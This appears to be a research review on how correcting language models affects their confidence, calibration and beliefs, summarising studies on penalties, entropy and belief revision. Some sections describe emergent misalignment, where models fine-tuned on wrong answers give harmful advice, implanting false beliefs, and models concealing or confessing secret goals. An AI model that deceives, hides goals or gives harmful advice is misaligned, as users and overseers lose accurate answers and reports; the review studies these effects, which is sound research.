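| Reward the right answer at 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Reward it again at 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Penalise a wrong answer at 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Penalise a wrong answer at 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

In tests on three models, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.72 with the changes Hao and colleagues measured, compared with less than 0.1 for an earlier formula. Tang and colleagues changed the weight of penalties on particular tokens and found effects in the same directions. Stronger penalties raised entropy when applied to the most probable fifth of tokens and lowered it when applied to the least probable fifth.

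The four cases help explain why training on penalties alone keeps entropy high. A model mostly produces tokens to which it assigns high probability, so most of the penalties fall on those tokens. Penalising an answer the model gives confidently, such as "Sydney", should therefore flatten the distribution. But if the wrong answers come from another model or an old dataset, many will be improbable under the model being trained, and penalising them should sharpen the distribution through the squeezing effect.

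On this account, training a model to replace a mistake with the right answer raises entropy while the right answer is still unlikely, then lowers it once that answer is likely. A developer who stops soon after the model's answer changes could therefore leave the model less certain than one who trains until the right answer has a probability near 1.

### Entropy collapse and overconfidence

Jin and colleagues connect falling entropy with worse calibration. Before training, right responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally had a higher average log-probability per token than wrong ones. After GRPO, both kinds became more probable and the gap between them narrowed. Adding a term that pushed entropy down strengthened both effects, and terms that pushed it up weakened them.

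Jin and colleagues changed entropy deliberately, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation. But a term that spreads probability more widely almost automatically makes the model's responses less probable, whether right or wrong. The narrower gap is also weaker evidence of poor discrimination than it appears. If right answers have a probability of 0.90 and wrong ones 0.80, the gap in log-probability is 0.12. If those probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.98, the gap is only 0.01, although the right answers still rank above the wrong ones every time. Jin and colleagues made this comparison for full GRPO runs, but not for the runs with only rewards or only penalties.

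They also found that training on mathematics reduced the model's entropy on prompts from other subjects, though less than on mathematics prompts. Prompt entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the words of a question, not how confident it is in an answer. Still, the result suggests that training on one subject sharpens the model's predictions well beyond that subject.

### Whether penalties teach caution

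Zhu and colleagues describe training on penalties as preserving uncertainty and avoiding overconfidence. Their evidence is that entropy stayed high and that the model was less likely to get all eight attempts at a problem right. They did not compare confidence with accuracy, so their results do not show that penalising mistakes teaches a model to be cautious.

Entropy can be high even when a model is certain of the answer. Suppose a model uses each of two methods half the time to solve a problem, and both always give 12. The choice of method adds 0.69 nats to its entropy, but the answer never changes. Penalties may preserve this kind of variety because they let any correct solution gain probability. That would explain why the model's best of 256 attempts stayed so good, but it wouldn't show whether the model can recognise its errors.

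Penalties also set no target for confidence. In the earlier example, a model can't tell a hundred questions apart, and the answer to seventy of them is A. Penalising wrong answers pushes the model towards always answering A, just as rewarding right answers does, so it would end up certain of an answer that is right 70% of the time. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) states more generally that calibration doesn't emerge from a reward for correctness and has to be trained for. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) describes the same obstacle for token probabilities that Wang and colleagues found for stated confidence. If nearly all the sampled answers have a probability above 0.99, training has hardly any less confident answers to reinforce.

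A better argument for penalties is that they fall only on questions the model gets wrong. If their effect spreads mostly to similar questions, confidence should drop where errors are common and stay high elsewhere, which would improve discrimination. The limited evidence doesn't support this. In *Know When You're Wrong*, ordinary fine-tuning on right answers improved discrimination, while GRPO and DPO, which reward better answers and penalise worse ones, did not. Because both methods combine rewards and penalties, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalties.

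Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, directly tested whether entropy, calibration and discrimination change together. Without using penalties, they trained a small Qwen3 model for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions, whether right or wrong. They measured its confidence on 600 multiple-choice questions that were not in the training data. The model was so overconfident at the start that they first rescaled its probabilities to match its 57% accuracy, and they kept the same scaling afterwards.

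| Training | Confidence minus accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0 | 0.711 |
| Own answers | +0.049 | 0.704 |
| Own answers, with a bonus for entropy | 0.000 | 0.715 |
| Own answers, with less weight on confident tokens (focal loss) | −0.132 | 0.742 |
| Half own answers, half reference answers | −0.190 | 0.720 |

The entropy bonus kept the model calibrated but did not make it noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Focal loss improved that separation but made the model underconfident. In another run, Sumit and colleagues kept entropy on the model's own answers flat for all five rounds, but its confidence on the multiple-choice questions still fell seven points below its accuracy. That was a single run, but it shows that steady entropy on the training questions doesn't guarantee steady confidence on others.

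The last row of the table is the closest to ordinary correction. In each round, the researchers replaced half of the model's answers with reference answers from the datasets. A model this small probably got many of the questions wrong, so many of the replacements were in effect corrections. On the untouched questions, accuracy stayed at 57% but average rescaled confidence fell to about 38%, contrary to the view that replacing mistakes with right answers makes a model surer of everything. The result also fits the four cases, because rewarding a right answer to which the model had given a low probability raises entropy. Entropy on the model's own answers grew by about 31% a round.

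The drop could also come from the wording of the reference answers, which differs from the model's own. Learning an unfamiliar style could spread the model's probabilities more widely whether or not the answers are true. Replacing the same number of answers with false ones in the same style would test this. AUROC rose by only 0.009, within the variation between runs, so the model's confidence fell without clearly becoming better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

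## Whether the model believes the correction

Suppose a model is nearly certain that Sydney is Australia's capital. When its developers train it to answer "Canberra", the training doesn't mark the new answer as true. The model learns to state something that conflicts with the rest of its weights, much as it would if the new answer were "Oslo". Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowingly Wrong* that such training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

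Their argument starts from the claim that training a model on answers it believes to be false, even harmless ones, can make it misaligned, meaning that it gives harmful, deceptive or malicious answers. They claim that the effect is larger when the model still believes the original answer after training, because its answers then contradict what it represents as true. They add that when an update contradicts what a model has learned, the model has no internal way to tell whether the update is true. A true correction could therefore misalign a model that learns to repeat the new answer without coming to believe it. This supports a conclusion about confidence only if the misalignment also changes how sure the model is of its other answers.

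"Belief" here is shorthand for things researchers can measure, such as which of several answers a model is most likely to give, or whether its internal activations for a statement resemble those for true statements.

### How narrow training changes behaviour broadly

The argument builds on a surprising result called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on a broader set of 48.

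Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, mathematics and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. They used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features that had become more active, and a "toxic persona" feature controlled the behaviour most strongly. Adding this feature to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also reversed the change. Training on wrong answers in one subject can therefore strengthen a general disposition that the model could already express.

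The effect varies widely between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and it appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the task. For *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues trained eight models on 13 datasets and scored the change from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for another model.

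### Training on increasingly wrong answers

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on how strongly a model disbelieves its training answers. They prompted a model to give wrong answers to questions about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They then had it rewrite each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer was Madrid, and the most extreme was that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

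Qwen3.6-27B was fine-tuned on each level separately. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had assigned the training answers a lower probability. The correlation was above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another.

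They measured belief in two ways. The first was a multiple-choice question offering the right answer and one wrong answer from each level. They put each option in every position and averaged the probability the model gave it. The second was a truthfulness probe on the model's internal activations.

After training, the models' written answers were about as wrong as the ones they had trained on, but their multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the right answers. The probe, however, became less able to distinguish the training answers from the truth as those answers became more extreme. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

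Absurdity could also explain the effect, since the answers the model disbelieved most were also the most nonsensical, and the experiment can't separate the two. However, Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment in GPT-4o than obviously wrong advice did. Their scoring may partly explain this, since they excluded absurd replies as incoherent and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of them. Wrong mathematics answers don't always have a large effect either. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, one dataset of such answers produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the standard eight questions, although a separate test found more deception.

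### Updating a single fact

A second experiment is closer to an ordinary correction, because each model learned a new answer about only one fact. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts that Qwen3.6-27B already believed, such as the result of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. For each fact, they generated three versions of the answers to 120 questions.

One version stated the true outcome. For the "instructed-false" version, the researchers told the model writing the answers to base them on a false claim, such as that Britain had voted to remain, and never to acknowledge that it was false. For the "immersive-false" version, they described a world in which Britain had voted to remain, including the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. They removed these instructions before training, so the trained models saw only the questions and answers.

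The researchers then used the probe to measure how far the true fact survived:

$$\text{surviving belief}=\frac{\bar s_{\text{true}}-\bar s_{\text{false}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar s_{\text{true}}$ and $\bar s_{\text{false}}$ are the average probe scores for statements of the true fact and the false one, and $\sigma$ is the spread of scores on unrelated prompts. If the averages are 3 and 1 and the spread is 2, the surviving belief is 1. A negative value means the false fact has replaced the true one.

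All the models trained on instructed-false answers stated the false fact, but those that still believed the true one more strongly were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.77 on one set of questions and 0.96 on the other, though the 0.96 is based on only 11 facts. It excludes one about Pluto, where the model was more misaligned than its remaining belief predicted. The immersive version usually left less belief in the true fact, and it caused less misalignment on at least 11 of the 12 facts. Even at the same level of remaining belief, misalignment rose more slowly with the immersive version, so belief can't explain the whole difference.

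The probe results from the two experiments are hard to reconcile. In the first experiment, misalignment was highest where the probe was worst at separating the trained answers from the truth, whereas in the second it was highest where the probe still separated them clearly. Both patterns count as inconsistency in some sense, but no single reading of the probe predicts misalignment in both experiments.

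The instructions may also have left traces in the answers. A classifier that only counted words told the two false versions apart 89% of the time, though its accuracy fell to 60% on a fact it had not seen. Nadaf describes a theory that training data shifts a model's general picture of the author. If so, answers written under an instruction to mislead might teach a model to behave like a dishonest author. A developer's honest corrections would contain no sign of dishonesty, even if the model strongly disbelieved them.

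### Drift towards overconfidence

The first experiment provides the most direct evidence about general confidence. Each trained model answered 50 neutral questions, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured how far its activations had moved along eight persona vectors, which are internal directions associated with character traits. The activations moved most along the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and the shift was larger when the training answers were more wrong.

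Movement along an "overconfidence" direction means that the model's activations look more like those of an overconfident speaker, which could reflect a blunter tone. It doesn't measure calibration or show whether the model gave its answers higher probabilities, stated more confidence, or became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested the models on MMLU and found little loss of accuracy in most cases, but they did not report calibration. Comparing confidence with accuracy on those questions would have tested calibration directly.

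The direction may also partly measure falsehood. When the researchers ran the training answers through a smaller model that had not been trained on them, the same three traits scored higher as the answers became more wrong. For example, a flat statement that the Eiffel Tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico sounds overconfident regardless of who makes it. In the single-fact experiment, the false datasets scored higher than the true ones on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but overconfidence did not stand out.

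### The untested case

The experiments compare true answers that the model already believed with false answers that it didn't. A real correction of an error the model firmly believes falls in neither group, because the corrected answer is true but the model doesn't already believe it.

| | Model already believed the answer | Model believed something else |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is true | No rise in misalignment | Not tested |
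| Answer is false | Not tested | Misalignment, to varying degrees |

The claim that true corrections have the same effect as false ones is therefore an inference. Some of the facts that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues discarded might provide a way to test it. They started with 20 facts and dropped those for which the original model did not believe the true outcome. All the dropped facts were events that happened after the model's training data ended. If the model favoured the false outcome for any of them, training it on the true one would be a real correction.

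True corrections may have a milder effect. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital has probably also read that the country's parliament is in Canberra, so the right answer fits other things it has learned. If that helps the model believe the correction, we should expect little misalignment, based on the single-fact results.

But fine-tuning sometimes fails to teach a model the correct answer. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, fine-tuned models on ten datasets and retested them on the same examples. After training converged, the models still failed on about 15% of them. One cause they identify is that the original model was highly confident in a wrong answer. When they pretrained the models further on documents about the disputed facts and fine-tuned them again, accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.8 points on four sets of questions. These models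 failed to give the right answer at all, whereas the argument in *Knowingly Wrong* concerns models that give an answer without believing it. Xue and colleagues did not measure confidence in other facts.

### How deeply new facts take hold

The method of correction affects whether a model believes the new answer. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with 24 false facts, such as the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They call a belief deep if the model uses it in related tasks, keeps it when challenged and represents it internally the same way as things it already knew.

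To test whether the model would use what it had been taught, they asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. To test whether it would hold to the claim when challenged, they told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, or had another model argue with it for four turns. They also applied truthfulness probes to its activations.

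The study compared three methods of getting a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to believe a false fact. Putting the fact in the prompt changed the model's answers to related questions, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. AlphaEdit, the editing method that projects its changes to the weights so that they are designed to leave other facts alone, did poorly on all the tests. Synthetic document fine-tuning trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true. This usually produced beliefs that the model used and defended, even when it reasoned for longer.

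Facts that contradicted basic knowledge were the main exception. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law in physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

A stricter probe also found differences that the ordinary one missed. Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model, then trained a probe to separate true from false across these and 20 untouched facts, testing it each time on a fact left out of its training. The probe still classified most of the false facts as false, but not the most plausible ones learned from documents. They point out that a probe may also pick up quirks of the generated text, so separating two statements doesn't prove that the model disbelieves one of them.

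These results make narrow edits a natural place to look for the effect in *Knowingly Wrong*, since an edited model can state a new fact without using it elsewhere. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested only fine-tuning with LoRA, so it is unknown whether edits cause similar misalignment. Even training on documents doesn't always change behaviour. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's answers to direct questions but not its behaviour on later tasks.

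### Giving reasons and checking uptake

If the argument holds, developers should train a model on the reasons and context for a correction as well as the answer. For Australia's capital, that could mean documents about Canberra's founding, its parliament and its embassies. Repeating the old error to deny it may reinforce it. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false can make the models believe the claim.

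Developers would also need to test whether the model believes the correction or only repeats "Canberra". They could offer Sydney as a multiple-choice option, ask which city a new ambassador to Australia would move to, and challenge the corrected answer. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, caution that behaviour alone can't prove belief, so they also decoded a model's internal activations into words as it answered and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) concludes that a model's behaviour and probes of its activations can each mislead alone but are more reliable together.

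Extra context may make a model worse at judging other facts. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* similarly reports lower probe scores for unrelated truths. Both results come from training on false documents, so developers would have to test whether true ones have the same effect.

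## Whether errors count as evidence about the model itself

Someone who has believed for years that Sydney is Australia's capital may wonder what else they have wrong when they learn that it is Canberra. A language model that generalized from its corrections in the same way would become less confident about facts its developers hadn't corrected. How much its confidence should fall depends on how the developers found the errors.

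### What four errors justify

Suppose a reasoner wants to know how often it is right when it is 90% sure. It can represent its belief about this unknown rate with a Beta distribution. Beta($a$, $b$) works as if the reasoner had already seen $a$ right answers and $b$ wrong ones, and its mean is

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Each newly checked answer adds 1 to $a$ if it is right and 1 to $b$ if it is wrong. A reasoner that starts with Beta(18, 2) expects to be right 90% of the time.

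Suppose someone checks ten of these answers at random and finds four wrong. The belief becomes Beta(24, 6), and its mean falls to 0.80. The reasoner should now say 80% instead of 90%, even for answers that nobody has checked.

Developers looking for errors to correct are more likely to check many answers and keep only the wrong ones. Suppose they check 40 answers and find 4 errors. If the reasoner sees all 40 results, its belief goes from Beta(18, 2) to Beta(54, 6), and the mean stays at 0.90 because it expected 4 errors in 40. But if it sees only the 4 errors and treats them as a random sample, its belief becomes Beta(18, 6), with a mean of 0.75, which is too low.

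| Answers checked to find four errors | Belief afterwards | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(24, 6) | 0.80 |
| 40 | Beta(54, 6) | 0.90 |
| 400 | Beta(414, 6) | 0.99 |

The same four errors can therefore justify lower, unchanged or higher confidence. If the developers search until they find four errors, they will succeed at any accuracy below 100%, so the list alone is no reason to change the estimate of accuracy. A very long list would be some evidence about accuracy, but only to someone with an idea of how many answers the developers could have checked.

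The right amount of change also depends on how firm the original belief was. With Beta(180, 20), which has the same mean but ten times as much evidence behind it, four errors in ten random checks lower the mean only to 0.89. The subject of the errors matters too. If all four are about Australian cities, they are stronger evidence about the reasoner's knowledge of geography than about its knowledge of chemistry.

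A set of corrections normally contains the model's errors and the right answers, but not the number of answers checked. Without that number, the model's error rate is unknown, so the corrections justify little change in its general confidence. Training on confidence labels provides information about the error rate, because the labels are based on the model's accuracy across a whole dataset.

### How edited models revise related facts

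Language models don't necessarily update as this reasoner does. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) compared the two. They used Wikidata to build an artificial world with 100,000 facts, and trained a small model with 83 million weights on sentences about it. Some facts made others more likely. For example, a person who had studied at a school of architecture was more likely to be an architect.

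Their ideal reasoner starts with one imaginary observation of every possible answer, then adds $n_i$, the number of times the training text gives answer $i$:

$$p_i=\frac{1+n_i}{\sum_j (1+n_j)}$$

This is the Beta rule extended to more than two outcomes. If there are three possible schools and the text names them 7, 2 and 0 times, their probabilities are 8/12, 3/12 and 1/12. For a fact that depends on another, such as a person's occupation, the reasoner averages over the possible schools:

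$$p(\text{occupation})=\sum_{\text{school}}p(\text{occupation}\mid\text{school})\,p(\text{school})$$

Suppose 60% of one school's graduates are architects, compared with 5% of other people. If an edit raises the model's probability that someone attended that school from 0.10 to 0.95, its probability that they are an architect should rise from about 0.11 to 0.57.

Hase and colleagues edited the model with a very small LoRA update and compared its probabilities with the ideal ones. The model always gave the new answer to the edited question. But when the edit should also have changed the most likely answer about a dependent fact, the model gave the right answer only 1% of the time. The average gap between its probabilities and the ideal ones grew from 0.34 to 0.59 for dependent facts, but changed by at most 0.01 for facts about other subjects.

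The experiment tested the model's beliefs about the artificial world, not about its own accuracy. But if a model doesn't revise a person's occupation after an edit to their education, it seems unlikely to reason from the edit to a new estimate of its own reliability. Larger models might do better, since this one lacked basic logical abilities even before editing.

Edits leave out information that a rational reasoner would need. For example, a request to make a model say that the Space Needle is in London gives no source or evidence. To work out the ideal response, Hase and colleagues had to decide how much evidence each edit represented. They counted it either as 1,000 observations or as just enough to make the new answer 95% probable. They also doubt that a few training steps on a new answer would trigger any process of revising beliefs, because a model never needs one to learn to predict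 text from a fixed collection. They cite contrary evidence from work in which models learned more during fine-tuning from sources that had proved informative.

### Learning from failures in a conversation

A prompt can also show a model its errors without changing its weights, and can give it a fair record of both successes and failures. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine paid programming contracts. Before each one, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. It earned $1 for a working solution and lost $1 for a failed one. All earlier contracts, decisions and results stayed in the conversation.

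The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could solve about half of them, and ran 512 series. A model that accepted or declined every contract would break even on average. GPT-4.1's predicted success rate hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became somewhat less overconfident and much more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of them, and its profits rose. GPT-4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet models also improved.

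Most of this improvement came from declining more work. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, rose slightly for many models and fell for several smaller ones. Seeing their failures made these models more cautious, but not much better at predicting which tasks they would fail. A model can still profit from being more selective if its estimates are better than chance. For example, if it declines the half of the contracts it is least sure about and succeeds on 65% of the rest, it earns an average of 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 15 cents, per contract offered.

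All the models still predicted success rates above 50% at the end, but they had seen at most eight results by the ninth contract, so this doesn't prove that they ignored the evidence. A reasoner that started with a Beta(18, 2) prior and saw four successes and four failures would still expect to succeed 79% of the time. But GPT-4.1's estimates barely moved, which would make sense only if its initial belief had been much firmer than that. Barkan and colleagues found that the models made reasonable decisions given their estimates, so the main weakness was in the estimates.

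The newest models in this test were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and the researchers switched off their step-by-step reasoning so that the models gave their estimates before attempting the task. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026), a later experiment on six open models, also found that feedback could change confidence without making it more informative. Each model was given word pairs. In some, it had to repeat a second word supplied by the user, and in others it had to produce the second word itself. Later in the conversation, it had to say where each word had come from and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. In half of the runs, it was told after each judgement whether it had been right.

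Feedback slightly lowered confidence. Confidence ratings averaged 0.06 points higher for right judgements than for wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower for right judgements than for wrong ones with it. Both differences are tiny on a six-point scale, so confidence was almost useless for finding errors with or without feedback.

In the shorter conversations, Llama 3.3 70B got better at identifying the source of each word after feedback, but its confidence had an AUROC of only 0.34, well below chance. This was mainly because its confidence differed between its own words and the user's. Among the user's words, feedback improved the match between confidence and accuracy. The smallest Gemma model began to attribute its own words to the user and the user's words to itself. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that telling a model only whether it was right or wrong may not be enough to make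 its confidence more accurate, because this doesn't explain the mistake.

Seeing a mistake can even make a model more likely to repeat it. When an AI agent calls a software tool incorrectly, the surrounding program usually adds the failed call and its error message to the conversation. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how this changed the probability of the same call in six small models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights. If $a$ is the failed call and $C$ the conversation before it, the quantity is

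$$\log p(a\mid C)-\log p(a\mid C,\text{ failed call},\text{ error message})$$

A positive value means the model has become less likely to repeat the failed call. The value was negative for every model, at about -1.03 per token, which is equivalent to making each token of the failed call 2.8 times as probable. When the choice was limited to four calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

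Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that gave no sign of success or failure. 83% of the effect remained, so most of it came from the models' tendency to copy text already in the conversation. The error message itself had a small effect, which on program repair worked against the copying but was too weak to outweigh it. Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

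These results therefore measure repetition and are weak evidence of how sure the models were of their own abilities. They also come from models far smaller than those in most commercial products. An ordinary correction to the weights avoids the repetition problem because the training example contains only the right answer.

### Training on a belief about oneself

Training can make a model behave as though it doubted its abilities, even if the training examples contain no factual questions. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) drew on a theory from cognitive therapy by the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, who held that a few core beliefs about the self shape how a person interprets events, what they remember and whether they keep trying. Wu and colleagues tested whether training a model on reactions that express one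 such belief would change its other behaviour in the same direction.

The researchers had GPT-4o write short first-person reactions to 173 everyday situations, such as a late bus, from the perspective of someone holding each of six beliefs. Three beliefs were negative (that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable) and three were their opposites. GPT-4o wrote about 343 reactions for each belief. The situations and questions were the same for all six, and words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions. The researchers then used LoRA to train a separate version of each of ten models on the reactions for each belief.

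A 96-question questionnaire written by clinicians tested the effect on topics the training had not covered, such as how the model explained events or coped with them. Each question had six replies, one for each belief. On those topics, the models chose the reply matching their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Training on neutral replies did not have this effect, and a general shift towards negative or positive replies explained only part of it.

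The test of abstention used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, with "I don't know" as an extra option. The researchers had predicted that a model's believing it was incapable would affect this test most. They measured the probability of "I don't know" in five pairs of trained models, each with one "incapable" and one "capable" version. The table gives this probability for the questions that both versions answered correctly without the extra option. The last two columns give the difference between the versions in percentage points.

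| Model | "Incapable" version | "Capable" version | Difference | Difference on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first run | 9.8% | 3.1% | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second run | 12.1% | 4.4% | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, third run | 12.9% | 3.7% | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 16.7 | 15.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 11.1 | 11.9 |

The "incapable" versions were therefore about three to six times as likely to choose "I don't know" on questions they could answer. Without that option, the two versions' accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points, so the "incapable" versions had not lost knowledge. "I don't know" appeared in 4 of the 343 "incapable" replies and 5 of the "worthless" ones, yet training on worthlessness had a smaller effect in every pair, so the "incapable" versions had not simply learned the phrase. However, three of the 173 situations involved being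 tested or not knowing something, which may have contributed to the effect.

The last two columns show that "I don't know" gained almost the same amount on all questions as on those that both versions got right. If the models had become more cautious mainly where they were wrong, the gain would have been larger on all questions. The training therefore made them more cautious without making them better at recognising their errors. The "incapable" versions also stated lower confidence, by 0.7 to 2.3 points on a scale from 1 to 9, but training on worthlessness lowered it by about as much, so the drop wasn't specific to beliefs about competence.

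All of these comparisons are between two trained versions. Some of the difference in abstention may come from the "capable" version abstaining less than the original model, so the figures don't show how much more the "incapable" version abstained than the original did.

Wu and colleagues also told the models that their answers to 100 mathematics problems were wrong. The "incapable" versions were 9 to 14 points more likely than the "capable" ones to stop instead of trying again. So a model's trained picture of itself can affect how it responds to correction, but this result doesn't show that corrections create such a picture.

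Unlike this training data, ordinary corrections contain no remarks about the speaker's abilities, and they show the model giving one right answer after another. If a model did infer something about itself from them, it would more plausibly infer that it is competent, which would make it more confident. This effect might be stronger because corrections normally appear as the model's own replies. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift on the questionnaire was 22.0 points when the reactions appeared as the model's own replies, but 11.2 points when the same sentences appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. No experiment here tested this inference, and it does not cover the persona drift seen after training on false answers.

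### Admitting an error and suspecting one

Some developers train models to report their own failures, which might seem a more direct way to teach doubt. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a report after its answer when a system message requests one. In the report, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, the reward for the report depends only on its honesty and completeness, and admitting a failure never lowers the reward for the main answer.

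In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. This rate depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how honest it is. If it broke instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would be hiding or missing about a fifth of its failures. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before this training, so some of the improvement may come from more thorough reports.

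OpenAI found that wrong confessions were usually due to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not realised it had made a mistake. A model can be honest about the errors it recognises and still be overconfident in its other answers. Suppose it gives a hundred answers with 95% confidence and twenty are wrong. On a second look, it recognises and admits eight of the errors. It is still 95% confident in the other twelve wrong answers, and training it to be more honest would not change that.

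Training a model to admit errors can affect its honesty in quite different situations. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In each conversation, the model answered a question and then truthfully said whether its answer was right. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers then gave the model a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights regardless of cost, told it to keep the goal hidden, and later asked about it. The original model always denied having a secret goal, while the trained one almost always admitted it, with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. F1 combines the share of secret goals that the questioning detected with the share of detections that were correct.

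The effect depended on training the model to give the wrong answers itself. When Li and colleagues put the wrong answers into the conversation and trained only the admissions, the model revealed no details of its goal. This may be because the original model was already honest about such errors, so the training had little to correct. Training it on wrong answers alone had lowered the accuracy of its later admissions from 99% to 72%, which left the honesty training more to correct.

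Researchers at Anthropic also found that honesty could carry over to unrelated facts. They trained models to report truthfully on their earlier lies, then tested them in five new settings. In three, the models had been trained to lie about particular facts absent from the honesty training. Average honesty across the five settings rose from 27% to 52%. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, the training covered situations where the model would otherwise have been dishonest.

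Training on true answers doesn't always have this effect. *models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes models trained to guess an author's gender, with final answers that were either true or false. The training changed the models' behaviour on questions about Chinese state censorship in the same way whether the training answers were true or false. In that case, the models do not seem to have taken the truth of those answers as evidence about how honest they should be elsewhere.

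Another experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to correcting a confident error. They chose very difficult questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. They trained one version to call this answer false and the right answer true, and another to do the reverse, in line with what the original model apparently believed. Honesty about secret goals mostly disappeared in the first version and largely returned in the second, even though the second was learning to call false answers true.

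Training a model to say "my answer was false" contradicts what it believes if it is nearly certain of "Sydney", but if it already recognises the error, the training changes whether it reports what it believes. Li and colleagues measured honesty and did not test confidence in other facts, so their results don't show whether either kind of training would make the model less sure of its next answer.
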